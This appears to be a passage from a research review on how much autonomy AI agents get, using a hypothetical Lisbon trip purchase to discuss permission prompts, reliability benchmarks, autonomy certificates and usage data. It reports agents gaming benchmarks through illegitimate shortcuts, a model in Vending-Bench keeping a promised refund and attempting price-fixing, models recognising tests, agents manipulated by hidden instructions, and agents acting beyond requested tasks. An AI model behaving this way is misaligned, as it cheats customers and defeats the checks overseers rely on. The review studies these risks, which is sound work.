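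5. Developers should therefore stop short of it and keep some human control.

The evidence is a review of research, product descriptions and industry surveys, so it better shows that the risks are foreseeable than how often they occur. In one example, which is close to the Lisbon purchase, an agent given access to a bank account to make shopping easier could also drain the account. In another, from 1980, US computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

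The scope of the proposed ban depends on how full autonomy is defined. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The agent that buys flights unasked is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but the ban doesn't cover it. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale, it is one level below the top because its developer still decides which functions it can use. Whether the ban covers coding agents is less clear. Mitchell and colleagues' scale describes the top level simply as a model that creates and executes new code, which Codex does every day. If full autonomy also requires going beyond predefined constraints, a coding agent confined to a secure environment doesn't qualify; otherwise, the ban covers products that millions of programmers could use now.

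Bounded tasks are a problem for the second and third steps. An agent with a €20 prepaid card and no other access can't lose more than €20, even if nobody supervises it. An agent with a €5,000 card may be riskier even if it asks before each payment, because its user may approve a bad one. Risk grows with autonomy if reach stays the same, but a small reach can offset a lot of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable, but make an exception for systems with contained effects, reliable alignment and very limited capabilities.

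Mitchell and colleagues could accept the prepaid card, because a spending limit is a predefined constraint. The example counts against a general rule that less human control means more risk, but it doesn't show that anyone should build an agent that can write code to get around its limits.

Human control also has drawbacks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what to permit. Participants described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue more than trust. This weakens the case for dropping the approval step after a thousand accepted purchases, because the user may not have looked at most of them.

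Approval requests can lead people to give up supervision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen a mode without prompts because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to asking the user is often to let another language model decide.

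A gate that asks only about risky actions can still interrupt most harmless tasks. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate, which asks about any action at R2 or above, to recordings of 1,209 harmless tasks and found that it would have asked 1,904 times. Of the 770 tasks the agent had originally completed successfully, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

Programmers can reduce the number of permission prompts by running an agent in a sandbox, which prevents it from affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxing depends on setting the boundary correctly, and it can't contain a purchase, which has to affect the outside world. The closest equivalents for a shopper are a card with a low limit and a signed mandate.

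The 1980 false alarm supports the case for human checks, but the people involved could check other warning systems, while a user who approves a trip usually sees only what the agent presents. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action. For the Lisbon trip, telling the user that the ticket is non-refundable would help more than asking them to confirm the €580 again.

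The argument against full autonomy is strongest for agents that can write their own code and reach many systems. For shopping agents, it matters more to enforce firm limits outside the model and to save the user's attention for purchases that are hard to reverse.

### What outsiders can check

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but didn't test the agents' behaviour.

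The outline of an agent's permissions is fairly easy to find. Developers often publish which actions need approval, and 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. But the published documentation doesn't show which settings a particular company uses. HubSpot's business agents, for example, require approval by default, though customers can have them run in the background without it.

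Outsiders with access to the product can test an agent's ability, its generality and the complexity of the goals it can handle. Developers offer them little help. Only 9 of the 30 agents came with published results on capability tests, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. A test result also applies only to the version tested, and the developer can replace the model the next day.

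An agent's list of tools shows part of its reach, but the accounts and spending limits that a user connects are private. Reversibility depends on the action, and outsiders can't always check it. A hotel's cancellation terms are public, but only a company itself knows whether it has a working backup of its customer records.

Supervision is the hardest to observe. A company can announce that a person approves every payment, but outsiders can't see whether that person spends two minutes or two seconds on each. Even the companies involved may not know everything about the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that a business using an agent-building platform can't inspect the underlying model, and the platform can't foresee every way the business will use the agent.

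## Testing what an agent can do unaided

Before release, testers can measure an agent's ability on set tasks, including how long a task it can finish, how often it succeeds when it repeats a task, and how well it buys in a market full of other agents. Two other methods assess autonomy itself, by reading the agent's code or by finding out how little help it needs. An agent may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so one that can finish a week of programming might still book the wrong weekend one time in ten.

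### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran Anthropic's first office shop, at around 50 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at such a figure:

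1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The agent attempts each task six times. There are over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

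The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the probability of success is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*γ*). Here *t* is the length of the task, *γ* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026: a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and 1.5 hours is an eighth of 12, so 8^*γ* = 4 and *γ* = 2/3. A curve through those two points predicts the following:

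| Time a human expert needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 84% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 96 hours | 20% |

The curve puts the chance of success at 99% for a task that takes a person about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But someone who lets an agent buy non-refundable tickets wants a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%, so the headline 50% horizon is of little help to them.

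An agent can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is the time a task takes a person, though it is most often misread as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and they can also run for much longer than their horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By the same logic, a program that checks the Lisbon fare every hour for a month is repeating a very short task.

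### How far to trust the estimates

METR's tests no longer measure the best agents reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the tests included few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long ones. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

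On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier figures quite well, since the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 40 hours, or 5.6 doublings, in the 20 months between the two publications. But most of the human times for the new tasks are again estimates.

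The pace of growth is more certain than any one agent's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also depend on the statistical model, and METR found that correcting one mistake in its own analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

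Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

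None of these tasks involves shopping, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its tasks are also unusually well specified, with full instructions and a clear criterion for success, while the Lisbon request has neither. A stranger could plan the weekend in an hour and still get it wrong, because only the user knows whether a 6 a.m. flight is acceptable.

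The November results include some tasks that need this sort of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its staff then scored. The staff considered none of them useful, though Opus 5.5 came close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) had six models do actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

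In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to argue that real horizons are tiny. At 80% success, Naam gets about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and says that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios suggest that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to untidy ones. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the estimates are extrapolated from a different index of ability.

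### Succeeding every time

For a person who books eight trips a year, getting all eight bookings right matters more than the longest task an agent can manage. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of reliability in customer service. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, with a written policy, a database and tools for changing orders or bookings. Another language model plays the customer, following a script. At the end, a program checks that the database is in the correct state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

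Pass^*k* is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* tries at the same task. The older pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which suits programming, where a developer can discard failed attempts, but not travel booking, where a traveller can't simply discard the wrong flights. To estimate pass^*k* from *n* tries with *c* successes, testers divide the number of ways to pick *k* of the *c* successes by the number of ways to pick *k* of the *n* tries, then average the result over all tasks. If an agent gets three of four tries right, three of the six possible pairs contain no failure, so its pass^2 on that task is 50%.

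If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^*k* is simply *p*^*k*. Small failure rates then add up quickly:

| Success on one try | Success on all eight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |

Tries at the same task are rarely independent. Suppose an agent always books nine of ten trips correctly and always fails the tenth, which involves an infant. It averages 90% on one try, and its pass^8, the chance that all eight tries at a task succeed, is also 90% on average. An agent with an independent 90% chance on every try at each trip has the same average but a pass^8 of 43%. Users are better off with the first agent, because they can learn to book the infant's ticket themselves.

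Real agents fail partly at random and partly on the same tasks each time. GPT-4o, one of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one try. If the tries had been independent, it would have completed a task on all eight tries about 2% of the time. Its actual rate, called pass^8, was a little under 25%, so many of its failures must have been on the same tasks.

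Scores have risen a great deal since then. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), adds a telephone company whose simulated customers must use their own tools to change settings on their phones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported average single-try scores of 99.3% on the telephone tasks and 91.9% on the shop tasks. With an average of 91.9%, pass^8 could be anywhere from about 51% to 91.9%, depending on how much the failures are concentrated in the same tasks, so a shop that wants to use the agent needs to know its pass^8 as well.

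Newer models still lose accuracy when they have to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

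The exam includes no shopping tasks and draws on questions that some model had already got wrong, so an agent's failure rate on routine bookings could be lower. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. For purchases, this weakness matters most when agents operate websites through screenshots.

### Agents in a simulated market

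In *τ-bench*, the agent works for the seller and deals with only one customer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* to study what happens when agents represent both sides. Each customer's agent gets a request, such as a meal with certain dishes and outdoor seating. It searches for businesses, writes to them, receives proposals from their agents and pays for one. The customers, businesses and money are invented, so the researchers know which offer was best for each customer. They score the market by welfare, which is the value of what customers got minus the price.

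The strongest models came close to the best possible welfare when the search tool returned exactly the right businesses. They did worse with a more realistic search, and showing them more results tended to lower welfare further, because most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

All the models also favoured the first proposal to arrive. Bansal and colleagues found that answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. In the Lisbon case, a mediocre hotel with a fast agent would beat a better one that took a minute longer. Hotels would have a reason to spend money on speed instead of rooms. A developer could reduce the problem without changing the model by having the surrounding software collect offers for five minutes and show them to the model together in random order.

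Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attempts, while other models, including GPT-4o, could be led to send all their payments to the malicious business.

Showing the offers together wouldn't remove every bias. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents a mock shopping page and shuffled the products, prices, ratings and labels. Every model chose products in the top row more often, but the columns they chose from most varied by model. The agents chose products less often when they were tagged "sponsored" and more often when the platform endorsed them. Small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its seller's share of sales. Human shoppers have biases too, but if millions of people used the same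 model, its biases would affect all their purchases, and an update could shift those purchases at once.

These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. The method is still useful because it can reveal failures that users miss. In Anthropic's trial with real goods, people whose agents got worse prices didn't notice. In a simulation, researchers can compare every purchase with the best one available.

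### Good scores for bad behaviour

An agent's test score depends on what the scoring program checks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, while GPT-4o had scored about 35%. In the tasks it would pass, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged.

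The same test can fail an agent for being resourceful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test case in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy didn't allow. The model upgraded the ticket to a better cabin, which the policy did allow, and then moved the flight, since tickets in that cabin could be changed. The benchmark's expected response was a refusal, so the model failed the task. The customer might have been delighted, while the airline might have seen a loophole in its rules, and a single score can't represent both views.

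Agents also take illegitimate shortcuts to complete tasks. METR checks its runs for cheating, and Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Lassiter and Bent say that agents commonly exploit shortcuts and that current evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. They cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from Kapoor and colleagues, as an attempt to fix the problem by automatically analysing agents' logs as well as their answers.

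Another weakness is that many scores treat all mistakes alike. Lassiter and Bent describe a "tool dexterity index" that gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with 39 perfect searches and one wrong payment would score (39 − 1) ÷ 40 = 0.95, the same as an agent with 39 perfect steps and one clumsy search.

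*τ-bench* does better on this point, because an unwanted booking would show up in the final database. But it can't detect harm outside the database. An agent that sent the user's passport number to three unnecessary websites before getting the right ticket would still pass. Levy and colleagues (2024) designed *ST-WebAgentBench* to catch such cases by counting a task as complete only if the agent also followed rules such as asking for consent. Under this stricter count, the completion rate of the agents they tested fell by more than a third.

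Pressure to score well can encourage harmful behaviour. Vending-Bench, a simulation from Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine business for a year and ranks it by its final bank balance. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and that it had tried to agree prices with competitors. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. That makes the behaviour less surprising, but it is still relevant because sellers may give their agents similar instructions.

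Andon Labs also noticed that the model sometimes wrote about "in-game" time, so it may have known that the customer wasn't real. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work.

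Good and bad behaviour in a test are both harder to interpret when the model may doubt that the situation is real. It might ask before every payment because it suspects that someone is checking, or cheat a customer because it thinks the customer doesn't exist. Testers can make the simulation more realistic, but a convincing airline website with working payments is expensive to build, and testing on a real one can cost money.

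### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) avoid the cost of running the agent by reading its orchestration code, the software that controls which tools the model can use and when it stops. They score the code on impact, meaning what the agent can do and where, and on oversight, meaning how far people can watch and control the agent. An agent with high impact and little oversight ranks as more autonomous.

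They demonstrate the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. An inspector can learn a good deal from such code. For example, AutoGen has had a setting that makes an agent ask for human input always, only when the conversation is about to end, or never. Changing this one setting could turn a Lisbon agent that consults its user at every turn into one that never does, and an inspector would find the setting in minutes.

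Inspecting an agent's code can also show whether an approval step depends on the model, as it largely did in OpenAI's Operator, or is separate from it, as in ChatGPT Wallet. A few test purchases might not have revealed this difference, because both products asked for confirmation in ordinary use.

Code inspection is limited because outsiders often can't see a commercial agent's code, and users can change settings after release. The code may also contain a function for asking the user a question without showing when the model will call it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a safe preliminary check that takes few resources, but object that it misses how user and agent interact, which is what their five levels describe.

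### The least help that is enough

Feng and colleagues propose a different test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent does a set of tasks with a user, either a person or another AI system, available to help. Testers choose a target success rate, then look for the least help the agent needs to reach it.

The agent starts with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it ranks at level 5. Otherwise, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user gives advice and preferences, as at level 3. The user's involvement grows each round until the agent succeeds, and testers use a log of that involvement to determine the level. An agent at level 1 needs five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

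Here is how it might go for an agent with 20 trips to book and a threshold of 90%, using invented results:

| Round | What the user does | Trips booked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 2 | Approves or rejects each basket | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| 3 | Also answers questions about preferences | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The agent ranks at level 3. It would have ranked at level 4 with a threshold of 75%. It might also have ranked at level 4 without that change if a more attentive user in the second round had caught enough of the bad baskets. The level therefore depends on the threshold and the user as well as the agent.

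A more serious difficulty is that Feng and colleagues base an agent's autonomy on what its designers intended, but this test measures how much help the agent needs to do well. The two agree if the agent has an approval step that it can't get past, since it will then fail the first round however able it is. But suppose the agent in the table has no such step, because its designer lets it pay without asking. In use, it would buy 20 trips alone and get eight of them wrong. It is at level 5 by design but only level 3 by test, because its mistakes make it look less autonomous in the test.

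The result is still useful as a recommendation to buyers. This agent needs a user who answers its questions, and a company that offers it without one is giving it too much autonomy for its ability. Testers could report the level of autonomy an agent was designed for alongside its tested level, and a gap between the two would be a warning to buyers.

### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose using such tests to support autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy. A developer would apply to an independent body, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests,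 then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or argument.

The certificate would be included in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. Someone combining several agents could use it to predict how they will work together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

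Feng and colleagues also hope that certificates will improve companies' safety rules, some of which treat an agent as riskier once it can complete a dangerous task alone. They point out that an agent may be nearly as risky if it needs only one click of approval for the same task. This is a good reason to examine what each approval involves, but it also means a level 4 certificate would be weak evidence of safety.

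It is hard to prove by testing that an agent's autonomy is no higher than a given level. Suppose an agent asks before paying in all 300 of its test purchases. An agent that skipped the question 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a million purchases would include about 10,000 that nobody approved. An agent that recognises the test could ask every time during it and skip approval more often in real use. The code would give stronger evidence of a payment limit if it showed that no payment can go through without approval. Assisted evaluation could then cover behaviour that depends on the model, such as whether the agent asks the user about a 6 a.m. flight.

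A certificate would apply only to the agent and environment that the body tested. A change to the model, the prompts, the tools or the environment could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to apply again, perhaps through a quicker procedure for small changes. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent should ask.

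Consumer agents change often. The company may replace the model every few months, and a user who connects an email account gives the agent both a new tool and a new environment. On a strict reading, the agent's certificate would lapse as soon as the user connected the account. An issuer would instead have to certify a range of permitted configurations, such as any in which the agent can reach the user's money only through a wallet that requires approval.

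## How much autonomy people give agents in use

A user may still approve every step taken by an agent that can work alone. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic looked at how closely people supervise agents in practice. It defined agents broadly, requiring only that they have tools for taking actions, because the company can see which tools its models call but often knows little about the software its customers build around them.

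The study uses two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see how long the agent works, when the user interrupts and whether the user has turned off approvals. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that outside customers run on Anthropic's models. These agents do a wider range of work. But Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so a booking agent's flight search and its payment would appear as two unrelated records.

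### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude itself rated the customers' tool calls, reading each one along with the instructions and conversation that led to it. It scored both risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that nothing happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means that it appears to be working independently. Anthropic set no criteria for the levels in between, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. It then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores:

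| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Showing medical records to users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |

Restaurant bookings scored only 3 to 4 on autonomy. This score differs from Feng and colleagues' levels, which depend on the user's involvement. Claude would give a low score to an agent told to book a table for four at eight o'clock at a named restaurant, even if the agent booked without asking. The Lisbon request leaves much more open, so it would probably score higher. The risk score for trading looks low for something that can lose a lot of money, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

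Across the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic checked Claude's ratings and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats such figures as upper bounds. The ratings could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

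The 0.8%, or one call in 125, is a share of calls, not of tasks. Like an average over all of an agent's actions, it gives a payment no more weight than a search. The figure could be the same whether most agents do nothing irreversible or every agent does something irreversible once in a long task.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was therefore in rare, ambitious uses.

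People also changed how they supervised the agent as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

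The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of its stops were requests for approval.

### Is there autonomy to spare?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they get. It notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks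 that take a person nearly five hours about half the time, whereas the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument, and Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, which would remove the apparent gap.

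The staff figures are also ambiguous. Anthropic released a better model during those months, so its staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. In that case autonomy kept pace with ability, and there was no overhang. The longest turns had grown smoothly, but they became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday. Turn length evidently depends a good deal on who is using the agent and for what. A turn may be short because the user wanted a small change to one file, not because they withheld autonomy.

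It is still plausible that many programmers could approve fewer steps without much harm. They can test code and discard it before anyone else uses it, which Anthropic notes makes software unusually easy to supervise. Nearly half of the customers' tool calls were for software engineering. The case for fewer approvals doesn't carry over easily to shopping, because people can't test a purchase such as a non-refundable ticket before they pay for it.

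### Later figures

Stanford researchers have since collected data independent of Anthropic's records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. To keep the results comparable, it measured turns only in the Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, broadly consistent with the earlier study.

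Their results on supervision are less reassuring. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, so here people stepped in more often than the agent asked. Interruptions were a small part of users' corrections. After about 46% of prompts, users objected once the agent had finished, for example by reporting that something didn't work. This is a good way to supervise unreleased code, but a traveller who objects to a finished booking may still have to pay for it.

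Baumann and colleagues also found that agents wrote virtually all the committed code in more than half of recent sessions, up from under 20% in February. Those commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of projects people hand over completely, rather than from lighter supervision.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which counts of minutes and interruptions don't show. It separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). A model read each session and attributed the decisions to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. A prompt from an expert in the subject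 set off about 12 actions, and one from a novice about five.

For the Lisbon trip, choosing the destination and budget is planning, and choosing the website is execution. Choosing the hotel could be either. A programmer may not care which command the agent uses to find a file, but a traveller has to stay in the hotel it picks. A traveller who leaves 80% of execution decisions to an agent may therefore give up more control over what matters to them than a programmer who does the same.

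Agents outside programming mostly do office work so far. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* sampled 1.2 million sessions of the company's agent for general work in May 2026 and found that the largest category was business processes and operations. Personal assistance, the category closest to booking a trip, made up 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*.

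### A new default

When the February figures on automatic approval were collected, Claude Code asked before each action unless users changed a setting. Anthropic reversed this default in August 2026 for new sessions on its individual and team plans, as its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. A separate classifier model now checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If a call is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

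Many users had already stopped reviewing every action. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let an agent do almost anything on a computer. Since the change, a new user who keeps the default settings gets an agent that would have counted as unusually autonomous in February. A rise in unattended work after August is therefore not evidence that people trust agents more.

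### What people catch when they are asked

Anthropic defends the new default partly on the ground that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed actions if 97% of them were fine. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may reject plans more often partly because they see more information about them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that plans and file edits come with the most informative displays, while most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line.

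An experiment in which the right answer was known provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

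The experiment also shows approval fatigue, the tendency to become less careful as requests pile up. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue is only part of the explanation, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the habit of accepting what an automated system proposes without enough checking, more likely explains those early approvals.

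The testers had little to lose because they were working in an artificial environment, and people might do better when protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, as fewer prompts let its agent work for longer. It reports a similar pattern in real sessions, where 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, it examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

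In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the Lisbon purchase. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

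This is how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when the agent asked:

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked after a model's review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
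| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group spent about 142 seconds on its 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. That is hardly long enough to exhaust anyone, yet people approved two in five of the actions they hadn't asked for. They were no stricter when the number of prompts was cut to ten. Asking less often may not be enough on its own to make approval work.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible, even though the agent had gone beyond its instructions. A traveller might be glad that it called the airport, and nobody was spending real money on the lounge pass. The last column also leaves out actions that a participant's rules had already allowed or blocked. Even with those included, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in that group, more than in either of the others.

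The rules failed mainly because people used them to postpone the decision. For spending, 31 of the 35 people in the third group chose "ask", and most of them then said yes. They could only choose one rule for all spending, with no ceiling, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have used a limit such as a €600 mandate. But it suggests that people want to be asked even about spending they would approve.

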